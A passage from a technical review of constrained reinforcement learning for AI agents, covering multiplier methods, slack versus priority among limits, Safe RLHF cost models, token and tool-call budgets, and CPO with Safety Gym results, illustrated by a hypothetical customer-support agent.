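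Calian and colleagues tried to balance reward and constraints automatically. In one of their methods, a second layer of learning adjusts the multiplier's step size. When a limit was unattainable, the multiplier settled at an almost fixed value instead of growing. This protected the reward, but it is close to using a fixed penalty whose weight is set by learning rather than by a person. *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that keeps the reward and costs as separate objectives and learns which preference among them meets the limits. Nobody has to set the weights by hand, but if no policy meets the limits, someone still has to choose among policies that break them.

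### Costs that rise together

Multipliers are harder to interpret when several costs respond to the same change. Suppose the operator drops the success floor and raises the cost limit to about $0.053, so that cost and latency both allow exactly 41.2% slow answers. The two paths are equally good whenever

0.08λ_cost + 17λ_latency = 0.20.

A cost multiplier of 2.5 with a latency multiplier of zero satisfies this equation, and so does a cost multiplier of 1.25 with a latency multiplier of about 0.0059. Training can end at either pair, depending on the starting values and step sizes. Allowing one more cent per request would not raise success, because the latency limit would still hold the slow share at 41.2%. Someone relying on the first pair would wrongly expect a gain of 2.5 percentage points.

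*LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) explains that updates also become unstable when two constraints call for nearly the same change to the policy, because small errors in the estimates can produce large errors in the computed step. Its method makes the overlapping directions perpendicular without favouring whichever constraint comes first. It represents each group of nearly parallel directions by the one with the tightest limit, but still enforces every limit that could matter in the next step.

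*LOCU* tests its method in two settings, one with a narrow feasible region and one with strongly coupled constraints. The method met all the limits in both settings and lost about 21% of its reward in each. The methods it was compared with often violated the limits, and lost 26–49% of their reward in one setting and 13–32% in the other. At least one of them therefore kept more reward, so the advantage of *LOCU*'s method is that it meets the limits. It can also start from a policy that breaks some limits and reduce those violations while trying to preserve the limits already met. It still assumes that a feasible policy exists, so it doesn't resolve a conflict like the one over the 80% promise.

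Fang and colleagues' experiment had three limits, but one was set at 100% and could never bind. They set the multipliers by hand, at 0.25, 0.125 and 0, which makes them fixed penalties. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks was 80.5% with the penalties and 56.5% without them for one set of models, and 82.3% and 50.1% for another. The controller trained without penalties sent every problem to the strongest model, and the test software diverted problems elsewhere once that model's allowance ran out. The experiment is good evidence for including limits in a controller's training, but it doesn't test limits that conflict.

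### Deciding in advance which limit to relax

An operator who expects a conflict can set how many points the agent loses for each unit by which it misses a limit. Suppose the support agent loses 1 point for each success below the 80% floor, 2 points for each dollar over the cost limit and 0.01 points for each second over the latency limit. Moving one percentage point of traffic to the slow path gains 0.0020 points and adds $0.0008 in cost, which loses 0.0016 points. The agent therefore keeps moving traffic past the cost limit until it reaches the latency limit, at 41.2% slow answers. Beyond that, each percentage point would lose another 0.0017 points for delay. At 3 points per dollar, the agent wouldn't exceed the cost limit at all. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) point out in *Resilient Constrained Learning* that a constant rate per unit is equivalent to a fixed penalty as long as the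 solution doesn't stay below the limits. The rate is therefore as hard to choose as the penalty.

Ranking limits in strict priority order avoids having to decide how much of one to trade for another. The method of Andrews and colleagues gives each limit a squared penalty and makes the lower-priority penalty vanishingly small compared with the higher-priority one. They prove that the method meets the higher-priority limit, then gets as close as possible to the lower-priority one, and only then optimises the original task. If both limits can be met together, it solves the ordinary constrained problem. The proof requires that the higher-priority limit be attainable and that the problem be convex, but training a neural network is generally not a convex problem.

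One test used a simulated car that learned from an expert driver. A pedestrian sometimes appeared close to the car, and stopping in time could require braking harder than the acceleration limit allowed.

| Training method | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert driver (no training) | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both limits, equal priority | 14% |
| Both limits, pedestrian safety first | 0% |

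When the two limits had equal priority, the car partly broke both. This toy example is a strong argument for ranking the limits explicitly when one protects people and the other can be relaxed, though it covers only two limits.

Hounie and colleagues instead relax each limit according to its difficulty, which they define as how much the main objective would improve if the limit were slightly looser. The penalty for relaxation rises as the limit loosens, and the method stops where the marginal penalty equals the marginal gain. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives u = λ/α for a penalty of (α/2)u², where u is the relaxation and λ is the limit's multiplier, so the limit with the largest multiplier is relaxed most. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023) extend the method to constrained decision processes in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their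 convergence guarantees require a policy that meets the relaxed limits with some margin, so they can hold even when the original limits conflict.

If the operator measures each relaxation as a fraction of its limit and uses the same α for all of them, the support agent relaxes the success floor by 3.1% and the cost limit by 0.5%. It relaxes the floor more because raising the success rate by 1% of the floor would use 6.4% of the cost limit. The table compares the results, all with the harm limit at 0.2%.

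| Rule | Slow share | Success | Cost | Latency | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack at the prices above | 41.2% | 78.2% | $0.053 | 10.0 s | 0.18% |
| Priority to cost and latency | 37.5% | 77.5% | $0.050 | 9.4 s | 0.18% |
| Priority to the success floor | 50.0% | 80.0% | $0.060 | 11.5 s | 0.20% |
| Relaxation by difficulty | 37.8% | 77.6% | $0.0502 | 9.4 s | 0.18% |

Relaxation by difficulty is attractive when nobody knows the right levels. In one of Hounie and colleagues' tests, on images of handwritten digits, it was 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate than strict constraints on all five versions of the data. But it also relaxes limits that the agent could meet. If the support agent is rewarded for success, has only the cost limit and uses an α of 1,250 with cost in dollars, it will spend $0.052 per request. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which applies the same idea to fine-tuning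 language models, notes that raising the penalty for relaxation tightens the limits and that an infinite penalty restores them, but restoring them would also restore the conflict between them.

Another experiment shows who can lose from this kind of relaxation. Hounie and colleagues trained one image classifier for many clients with different data and required each client's loss to stay close to the average. The method relaxed this requirement most for clients with many images from the rarer classes. When clients were compared with those of equal rank under strict constraints, 77–94% did better with the relaxed ones, but the largest gain in accuracy was 1.5–4.8 percentage points, while the largest drop was 9.1–23.3.

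### Rare harms and steady costs

Dividing each violation by its limit puts them all on a common scale but doesn't make them equally reliable. In a batch of 1,000 requests at the support agent's usual mix, random variation is about 2.4% of the limit for average cost and about 66% of the limit for the harm rate. At a true harm rate of 0.175%, about a quarter of batches contain three or more harmful actions and appear to break the 0.2% limit, while about 17% contain none. Measuring harm as precisely as cost would take around 730,000 requests. The harm multiplier therefore needs a much longer averaging window or a much smaller step size, and both delay its response to a real increase in harm.

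Some programs standardise each training signal by dividing it by its standard deviation. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) explains that the multiplier then weighs one standard deviation of cost against one of reward. For the support agent, a single harmful action is about 24 standard deviations from the average, so it can dominate an update. Each harmful action also counts for more as the agent improves. If the harm rate falls to a quarter of its old value, the standard deviation halves, and the action's weight doubles at the same multiplier. The paper standardises only the signal that trains the policy, and updates the multiplier from the measured cost of whole episodes, which keeps the limit in its original units.

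### Whether a safety limit should have slack

Calian and colleagues argue for slack because operators often set thresholds wrongly, having no simulator or reliable offline test to check them, and because many violations are undesirable but not catastrophic. An absolute rule can also fail, as with the support agent. If the operator put an unattainable limit of zero harm first and told the agent to get as close as possible, the agent would send every request down the fast path and resolve only 70%, because the smallest reduction in harm would outrank any number of resolved requests.

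Amaya-Corredor and colleagues argue instead that agents must not trade safety constraints, such as avoiding collisions, against reward. A penalty on slack permits that trade. Moving a request to the slow path adds 0.20 expected successes and 0.002 expected harmful actions, so the agent gains by exceeding the harm limit whenever the penalty is below 100 points per harmful action. The company benefits, but a customer suffers the harm. Relaxing limits according to difficulty is even worse for safety, because it weakens protection most where protection is hardest to provide.

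The better choice is a harm limit that is attainable and has no slack during training. A limit of 0.2% still accepts one harmful action in 500 requests, but people can debate that number before training starts. If a later version can't meet the limit, the operator can send requests to human staff instead of loosening it. Methods that tune safety thresholds automatically, such as the one proposed in *Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024), are useful for exploring what is attainable, but their output shouldn't become the limit without someone's approval. That person should be accountable for harm to customers and shouldn't be judged mainly on success or savings.

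The company can allow slack in the cost and latency limits because it can decide what cost and latency are worth. Its managers would then have to decide whether resolving 80% of requests instead of 77.5% justifies spending $0.06 per request and making customers wait 11.5 seconds on average, with the harm rate exactly at its limit.

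## Constrained training of language-model agents

A limit on harm needs something that can recognise harm in text. For language models, that is usually another model.

Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model, called the reference, makes the language model less likely to exploit errors in the reward model. When a single score combines helpfulness and safety, a very helpful but somewhat dangerous reply can score higher than a safe but less helpful one.

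### Safe RLHF and its learned cost model

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, split that judgment in two. Their method, which first appeared in 2023, asks people separately which reply is more helpful and which is more harmful. A reward model r learns from the first set of answers and a cost model c from the second. With x for the prompt and y for the reply, training then tries to

maximise E(r(x, y)) − β KL(π, π_ref) subject to E(c(x, y)) ≤ τ,

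where the KL term measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference and τ is the limit. Training enforces the limit with an ordinary multiplier on the average score.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes how the cost model learns from comparisons between replies and from labels that mark each reply as safe or unsafe. The labels set the score's zero point, so a positive score means unsafe. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that such training of Alpaca-7B, a small open model, lowered costs on prompts written to provoke harmful replies and raised helpfulness scores. But a fixed cost model supplied the cost scores, and the training is designed to lower scores of that kind, so the result is good evidence that the optimisation worked but weaker evidence about how much harm remained.

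The constraint limits the cost model's score, and the relation between that score and actual harm can change. Suppose the support agent's operator measures harm with a classifier that flags 80% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones. A flagged rate of 0.2% then corresponds to a true harm rate of about 0.125%. After some updates, the agent's remaining harmful actions may be harder to recognise. If the classifier now flags only 40% of them, the same flagged rate corresponds to a true harm rate of about 0.25%, which is over the limit. The multiplier doesn't respond to the increase, because the measured rate hasn't changed. An agent that keeps learning is especially prone to this problem, since every update optimises against the same classifier, whose training examples come from older versions of the agent.

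Averaging the scores causes a separate problem, even if the scores are perfect. With a limit of zero, up to six replies in 100 may score +15 if the other 94 score −1. If training makes the harmless replies blander, so that they score −2, up to eleven in 100 may score +15. Making safe replies safer therefore allows a larger number of harmful ones. Scoring each harmful reply 1 and every other reply 0, as in the support agent's harm rate, prevents this compensation but still permits harmful replies up to the limit.

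### Later attempts to strengthen the safety constraint

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) first object to learning harm scores by comparing replies. When annotators compare two harmless replies, they have to mark one as more harmful, which can push its score above zero, into the unsafe range. The safe and unsafe labels are supposed to prevent this, but k replies to a prompt yield k labels and k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. Five replies yield ten comparisons and only five labels, and Pandit and colleagues construct a case of this size in which a safe reply gets an unsafe score. The imbalance depends on comparing every reply with every other. With two replies per prompt, there is one comparison for two labels.

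Pandit and colleagues also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words. It gave an unsafe score of 0.70 to a reply that refused to help extract data from government databases and called the idea dangerous and unethical. Training against such scores penalizes a policy for refusing. They replaced the model with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, which agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time. They labelled any reply that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's apparent intent, so the classifier may treat some legitimate questions strictly.

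Pandit and colleagues also replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit, λ max(0, E(c) − d), where d is the limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempted this kind of penalty from their criticism. Exceeding the limit by ε adds a penalty of λε and can't raise the reward by more than its full range, so a large enough λ keeps the excess below ε. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.001, λ would have to be 1,000. In their experiments, Pandit and colleagues used a moderate λ instead of deriving one from this bound. The bound also applies only to the best possible policy, which training may not find. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the experiment changed the cost model and the penalty together, so it can't separate their effects.

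Pandit and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF because its guarantee holds only on average across training, while a user who tricks the model needs just one bad answer. They acknowledge that their own constraint is also an average over replies, but argue that a limit on every reply would make training depend on the single worst case and become brittle.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) goes further towards limiting bad answers by comparing the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference model. For every threshold, the new policy should be no more likely than the reference to produce a reply whose cost exceeds it, a condition known as first-order stochastic dominance. If 3% of the reference's replies score above +10, at most 3% of the new policy's may, however mild the others become. Under a limit on average cost, mild replies could offset the bad ones. The condition is only as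 protective as the reference, though, so the 3% remains acceptable.

Safe RLHF also gives no formal assurance that the trained model satisfies even the average constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds an assurance that holds with a chosen probability, using the kind of statistical test that an operator can also apply before a release. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model generates text. That would suit an operator who wants to tighten safety without another training run, but a learning agent would probably need recalibration after each weight update. Both methods still rely on a learned cost model, so an operator needs regular human labels on the current agent's replies to know what the cost scores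 mean.

### LACONIC and an average token budget

Length is much easier to measure. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and reinforcement learning tends to make it longer. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to solve as many problems as possible while its replies average at most B tokens. They limit the average rather than each reply because an olympiad problem needs more working than simple arithmetic.

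The standard method would subtract λ(L − B)/B from the reward of a reply with L tokens. Any positive multiplier λ then rewards further shortening, even for replies already well under budget. In a test on a small mathematics model with a budget of 550 tokens, replies shrank to fewer than ten tokens and accuracy fell from 40% to 8% before training recovered. Liu and colleagues therefore clip the cost at zero:

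c = max((L − B)/B, 0).

Each training step then works as follows:

1. The model writes several replies to each question, and each earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
2. The program subtracts λc. With a budget of 2,000 and λ at 0.4, a correct reply of 3,000 tokens scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
3. It compares each score with the others for the same question and makes the better replies more likely. This is GRPO, a common training algorithm for reasoning models.
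4. It changes λ by η(L̄/B − 1), where L̄ is the batch's average length and η the step size, and keeps the result between zero and a ceiling Λ.

The policy's penalty uses the clipped cost, but the multiplier's update uses the ordinary average, so short replies still offset long ones. When the average stays under budget, λ falls to zero and the model trains on correctness alone.

The ceiling prevents a wrong short answer from beating a correct long one. A correct reply scores 1 − λ(L − B)/B, and a wrong reply within budget scores 0. If no reply can exceed Lmax tokens, the correct one stays ahead as long as λ is below

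Λ = B/(Lmax − B).

Liu and colleagues trained with a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of about 4,000 tokens, which makes the ceiling 1.

Clipping changes the problem, so Liu and colleagues bound how much reward it can lose. The loss is at most the final multiplier λ times the average clipped cost of the best policy within budget. If B is the length budget and Lmax is the maximum reply length, λ can't exceed B/(Lmax − B). The average clipped cost is highest when every reply is either empty or as long as possible, which gives (Lmax − B)/Lmax. The loss is therefore at most B/Lmax. In their main experiment that is 0.5, or 50 percentage points of accuracy, which is a very weak guarantee, and they call the bound conservative. Using the actual final λ gives a more useful bound. For example, a λ of 0.05 would limit the loss to 2.5 points.

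The proof assumes that each step finds the best policy for the current multiplier and that the average length is known exactly. It also requires the average length to fall smoothly as λ rises and to be within budget when λ reaches its ceiling. The support agent's simple router would violate the smoothness condition, since its traffic jumps from all slow to all fast at 2.5 points per dollar. If λ's ceiling is too low to enforce the budget, the limit becomes a soft one, as in the previous section.

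### Accuracy and length on four benchmarks

The main test used DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, on four sets of mathematics problems. Pass@1 is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly on its first attempt.

| Training | Pass@1 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.06 | 5,176 |
| GRPO without a length penalty | 48.40 | 3,484 |
| Efficient-Reasoning (fixed penalty) | 47.19 | 3,277 |
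| L1-Exact (reward for a target length) | 44.56 | 3,904 |
| L1-Max (reward for staying under a length) | 45.42 | 2,231 |
| ThinkPrune (repeated pruning) | 49.71 | 2,819 |
| *LACONIC*, budget of 2,000 | 50.28 | 2,462 |

*LACONIC* lost 0.78 points and used 52% fewer tokens than the original model. The constraint accounts for only part of that saving, since GRPO alone cut length by 33%, probably because training stopped every reply at about 4,000 tokens and so gave no credit to answers that came later. Compared with GRPO, *LACONIC* used 29% fewer tokens. On the larger Qwen3-8B, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, it used 46% fewer tokens than GRPO and scored 2.77 points lower.

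An ablation, which changes one component at a time, better isolates the multiplier's effect. With a budget of 1,000, Liu and colleagues kept λ fixed at one of three values. At 0.01 the model scored 45.58 with 2,897 tokens, and at 0.05 it scored 41.53 with 1,528. With the adaptive multiplier it scored 47.05 with 1,643. They tried nothing between 0.01 and 0.05, but the adaptive run was more accurate than the run at 0.01 and used far fewer tokens. With a budget of 1,500, the adaptive multiplier's average lengths stayed between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens as the step size varied tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01.

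All these averages are above their budgets. The budget applied during training, when replies were limited to about 4,000 tokens, but the tests allowed 32,000. Suppose 90% of replies take 1,700 tokens and the other 10% would take 12,000. In training, the long replies stop at 4,000 tokens and the average is 1,930, within a budget of 2,000. With the higher limit, the same model averages 2,730. The questions also differed. The model averaged 1,556 tokens on the MATH benchmark and 3,976 on problems from AIME, a difficult school competition. The overall average gives each benchmark equal weight. An operator who wants a 2,000-token average in service has to train with the service's length limit and mix of questions, although that mix will change.

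### Tokens as a stand-in for latency

Liu and colleagues present the token budget as a way to meet targets for latency and computing resources. They found that each training step was 19% faster than with GRPO, but they didn't time the finished model answering users. A language model generates text one token after another, so shorter replies usually arrive sooner, but the time saved depends on what else the request involves. If the support agent's 20-second slow path consists of 10 seconds of writing and 10 seconds of waiting for databases, halving the tokens saves only five seconds. Token counts also don't include time spent queuing on a busy server, and an average token budget doesn't limit how long the slowest 5% of requests take.

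Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, come closer to measuring what a user experiences. They start training with loose limits and gradually tighten them towards the level required in deployment. When applied to a language model's reasoning, this method shortened the text and substantially sped up answers on consumer hardware. The speedup still depends on the machine, so an operator should set the release limit in seconds, but can train on token counts because the program can compute them immediately.

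### Limits on tool calls and requests for human help

An operator without access to a model's weights can still optimise its instructions. In *CAPO*, Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) optimise an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, without changing the model. They test customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with limits on transfers to a human, tool calls beyond those in a reference solution, and prompt length.

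The search keeps a pool of prompts and runs for up to six rounds. In each round it runs the agent with each prompt and scores the prompt by its success rate minus the weighted violations. One language model summarises what went wrong, and another rewrites the prompts using that summary and the current multipliers. The program then raises or lowers each multiplier according to the best prompt's costs and keeps the six highest-scoring prompts.

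Two of the rival methods, APO and GEPA, scored prompts with a fixed weight of 1 on every cost. With fixed weights, the limits have no effect on the ranking, because they add the same constant to every prompt's score. The third, MOPO, looked for prompts that no other prompt beat on every measure, which also makes no use of the limits. The airline results with GPT-5-mini show the difference:

| Prompt | Tasks completed | Transfers per 100 conversations | Excess tool calls | All limits met |
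|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | none | 35 | 105% | |
| Initial | 25% | 35 | 105.0% | Yes |
| APO | 25% | 10 | 141.0% | No |
| GEPA | 30% | 10 | 92.0% | Yes |
| MOPO | 45% | 25 | 156.0% | No |
| *CAPO* | 45% | 5 | 104.9% | Yes |

Across three domains and two models, *CAPO* met every limit in all six cases. APO and GEPA each did so once, and MOPO never did. Meeting the limits sometimes had a price. With GPT-5.1 on the airline tasks, *CAPO* completed 45%, compared with 55% for the initial prompt, which broke two limits. (The paper's text says that the best prompt within the limits never did worse than the initial one, but its own results table shows this drop.)

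These tests were small, with 20 airline tasks and 40 in each of the other domains. In the table, *CAPO* is under the limit on tool calls by 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9 points, so the prompt's true average is about as likely to be over the limit as under it. Dong and colleagues say they report whether the measured averages met the limits and don't guarantee that the true averages will.

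The method also depends on accurate cost measurements and a well-chosen step size. When Dong and colleagues added moderate random noise to the costs used to update the multipliers, the airline and telecoms agents each broke a limit, while the shop's agent stayed within all of them. Of the four step sizes tested, between 0.5 and 8, only a step size of 4 satisfied the limits in both the airline and telecoms domains. This range is much narrower than the one *LACONIC* tolerated, perhaps because six rounds leave little time to correct a bad step. When Dong and colleagues cut the airline's limit on excess calls to 50%, the multiplier rose to its cap and the search found no prompt that complied. This is a warning sign that the limit is unattainable, though a longer search might have found a compliant prompt.

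Limiting transfers in a real service requires care, because sending a difficult request to human staff is one of the safest things a support agent can do. An agent under pressure to avoid transfers may attempt refunds that it should have passed on, and these experiments had no separate limit on harm.

Dong and colleagues also trained the rewriting model and compared the result with training the agent's own weights under fixed penalties. With Qwen3-32B, the agent trained under the stricter penalties learned to stay within every limit by achieving almost nothing. It completed 0% of airline tasks, 12.5% of shop tasks and 2.5% of telecoms tasks. The better of the two trained-rewriter versions in each domain completed 25%, 45% and 30% within the same limits. The comparison can't show how much the adaptive multipliers contributed, because the two methods differ both in how they set the penalty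 weights and in which part of the agent learns.

The main tests measure tool calls instead of time. A separate airline run had nine limits, including one on latency. Latency violations stayed near zero throughout, so the run shows that an easy latency limit does no harm, but it didn't test whether the method can enforce one that is difficult to meet.

### The cheapest agent at a set reliability

The support company could also reverse its problem, requiring 80% success and looking for the cheapest mix. Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) study a problem of this form in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, using a cheap model and an expensive one. In each round, the cheap model reasons and answers. The expensive model, GPT-4o, then reads the reasoning, marks the answer right or wrong, and gives a short correction. This costs little because input tokens are cheaper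 than output tokens. A small trained policy then accepts one of the two answers or starts another round, with a maximum of four rounds.

The agent may follow several choices at once and return a set of answers. Reliability here means covering at least 90% of questions, where a question counts as covered if the set contains the correct answer or if no sequence of choices could have produced that answer. The agent follows every choice whose probability under the policy is above a threshold, and the program adjusts the threshold after each training question so that the miss rate approaches 10%. This is conformal prediction, a family of methods that choose the size of a set of answers so that it contains the correct one at a stated rate. After a final adjustment on 200 held-out questions, the guarantee holds whether or not the policy has settled, provided that new questions resemble the held-out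 ones.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, the results with Llama 2 as the cheap model were:

| Method | API cost of the test | Coverage | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' method | 6.55 cents | 90.2% | 2.35 |
| Constrained training, threshold set afterwards | 7.84 cents | 90.5% | 2.19 |
| Fixed thresholds on uncertainty (UALA) | 9.15 cents | 92.3% | 2.00 |
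| Constrained training, one answer only | 4.70 cents | 83.2% | 1.00 |

Si and colleagues report savings of up to 30% over other cost-aware methods. In the table, the saving over UALA is 28%, but coverage is about two points lower, a difference of roughly one standard error for 200 test questions. They measured monetary cost directly but counted only GPT-4o fees. They treated the cheap model as free, though a company would have to pay for the hardware to run it.

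The method averaged 1.34 rounds, compared with 2.00 for UALA, but the study didn't measure time, and each round needs both models in turn. The larger obstacle for a support agent is that the method returns a set of answers, and the agent can't send a customer two or three replies to choose from. Someone would have to pick one, and the 90% guarantee doesn't cover that choice.

### Budgets that the user sets

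All the limits so far were fixed before training. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) trains one agent to work with whatever budget the user names. The prompt includes the total and remaining budget at every turn. The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3.5, mainly on AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday requests by writing code that operates simulated apps. Separate versions had budgets in tokens, app calls or steps (turns of the agent).

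Even when told its budget of 36 steps, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model finished only 37% of tasks within it. Lamb and colleagues then compared eleven training objectives, ten of which took the budget into account. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, each objective's rate of success within budget fell below that of the best objective at each budget.

| Objective | Effect of overspending in training | Average gap |
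|---|---|---|
| Dual | Learned penalty of up to 0.5, plus up to 0.5 for the amount | 2.92 |
| Gate | Reward becomes 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | Penalty grows from the first action onwards | 3.75 |
| Gate-Neg | Reward becomes −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | Learned penalty of up to 1 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | Episode stops at the budget | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | Up to 0.5 for the amount only | 14.01 |

Rate and Dual keep a separate multiplier for each budget used in training, so that compliance with generous budgets can't offset violations of tight ones. Each multiplier rises when more than a permitted share of episodes exceed its budget. The multiplier and the penalty on the amount overspent each did poorly alone, but Dual, which combines them, ranked first. It beat Gate, which has no weight to learn, by only 0.41 points, and most comparisons rest on one training run each.

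Gate's strong result is consistent with the earlier finding that a limit on each episode's spending needs no multiplier if the agent can see how much of its budget remains. Developers of large models also use fixed penalties to limit spending. Lamb and colleagues took Gate-Neg from the training of Kimi K3 and Linear-Cost from that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Gate-Neg generally produced the fewest violations but lowered the success rate somewhat, so it suits an operator who would rather stay within budget than complete a few more tasks. No objective eliminated violations, and Lamb and colleagues advise adding a hard cutoff when the budget is strict.

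The agents also learned to fit more work into each step. With a budget of ten steps, three of the trained versions made about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. This is sensible if the operator pays per step, but it may save hardly any time if the calls run one after another and each takes a second. Lamb and colleagues leave latency and money to future work because both vary from one run to the next, even for the same action.

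### A web agent with a latency limit

*Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* gives separate multipliers to the number of requests, the measured average page latency and a penalty for failed operations, and adds a term for the mean of the worst failures. The tests covered between 800 and 1,500 tasks, such as comparing prices and filling in forms. With all these terms, the agent completed 80.5% of tasks, compared with 72.3% for unconstrained training. Its failure rate fell from 18.2% to 12.5%, and its cost per success fell from 0.45 to 0.32 (the paper gives no unit).

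The latency results are less convincing. The limit was an average of 600 milliseconds per page. Pages took 500–600 milliseconds for the unconstrained agent and 550–650 for the fully constrained one, so the constraint produced no visible improvement and part of the constrained agent's range was over the limit. The user may still have waited less, because the constrained agent made 6–8 requests per task instead of 10–12, which puts its total loading time at roughly 3.3–5.2 seconds, down from 5.0–7.2. That gain would have been visible if the limit had applied to the duration of the whole task.

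The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the settings differ in more than the constraints. The penalty factor for failures ranged from 1.0 to 1.5 in the unconstrained setting and from 2.0 to 3.5 in the fully constrained one. The stated limits also change, from 12 requests and a failure cost of 3 in the method description to 35 and 7 in the experiments. The limit of 35 requests was about three times what even the unconstrained agent used, so it can't explain why the constrained agent made fewer requests.

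## Checking each new version before it is released

A multiplier method can keep an agent's average cost within its limit over months of training and still produce individual versions that exceed it. An operator who releases one version at a time therefore needs assurance about the next one. The operator can restrict training to steps that are predicted to stay within the limits, or let training run and then test the finished version on data that wasn't used to make it.

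### Predicting the cost of a policy before running it

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed a training method meant to keep every policy along the way nearly feasible. The program has episodes from the current policy πₖ and must predict the cost of a candidate π. Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, accepts the candidate only if

C(πₖ) + E(A(s, a)) / (1 − γ) ≤ d.

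C(πₖ) is the current policy's expected total cost and d is the limit. A(s, a) is the extra cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. The average E uses the candidate's action probabilities but weights states by how often the current policy visits them, so the program can estimate this average from episodes it already has.

This estimate misses the combined effect of two changes. Suppose 10% of the support agent's customers write back after the first answer, and each follow-up costs $0.10 to handle. A candidate gives terser first answers, so 20% write back, and it handles follow-ups more thoroughly, at $0.30 each. The actual cost of follow-ups rises from $0.01 to $0.06 per customer. The estimate adds $0.01 for the extra follow-ups at the old cost and $0.02 for the higher cost at the old rate, and so predicts $0.04. If both changes were half as large, the error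 would be a quarter as large.

CPO therefore keeps each step small. It confines the candidate to a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most δ. If the program solves this restricted problem exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest amount, in any single state, by which the candidate's choice of action changes the expected cost. The bound is loose for long tasks. With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.01 and ε at 0.1, it permits an excess of 140, although a cost of at most 1 per step can't total more than 100. Bringing the excess down to 1 would take a δ of about 0.0000005. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that guarantees feasibility outright, but its steps would be too small to be practical when γ is close to 1. For the support agent's router, whose episodes last one step, γ is effectively zero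 and the bound allows no excess at all.

### Where the promise breaks

In practice, each CPO update goes as follows:

1. The program runs the current policy and estimates its cost, along with the slopes of reward and cost with respect to the model's parameters.
2. It treats reward and cost as straight lines and finds the best step within the trust region. This gives a new multiplier at every update, whereas a primal-dual method carries its multiplier over from the last one.
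3. If no step in the trust region meets the estimated limit, it takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and only reduces cost.
4. It shortens the proposed step until the estimates satisfy the limits.

The bound doesn't cover errors in these estimates. The linear approximations ignore curvature, and the final check uses the same batch of episodes as the step it is checking. If a batch of 1,000 support requests looks 0.12 cents cheaper than the true average, which is ordinary random variation, the program can raise the slow share from 37.5% to 39% and exceed the cost limit. The problem is worse for harm, because about one batch in six contains no harmful action. For that update, the program estimates zero harm and can't calculate how to reduce it. The recovery step begins only after a policy has broken the limit, and it may need several updates to get back within it.

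Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin by including the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state in the cost. They tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost near its limit. An ordinary multiplier usually met the limit by the end of training, but on one task its cost jumped partway through, when a four-legged robot learned to run. On that task, the robot violated the limit by a very large amount with a fixed penalty weight of 1, and never earned any reward with a weight of 5.

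Achiam then helped overturn this result in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, written with Ray and Amodei. The paper introduced Safety Gym and tested the methods on its 18 constrained tasks, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. PPO and TRPO are standard training algorithms, and CPO builds on TRPO. In the table, 1 is the score of PPO trained without constraints.

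| Method | Reward | Excess over the limit | Average cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO removed about 41% of the excess over the limit, and the multiplier methods removed more than 97%. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to meet the limit to its approximation errors and infer that these tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They ran each task only three times, tuned the settings by hand and left out the predictor that had given CPO its safety margin. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, the multiplier methods met the limit but achieved almost nothing, with rewards of 0 and 0.054.

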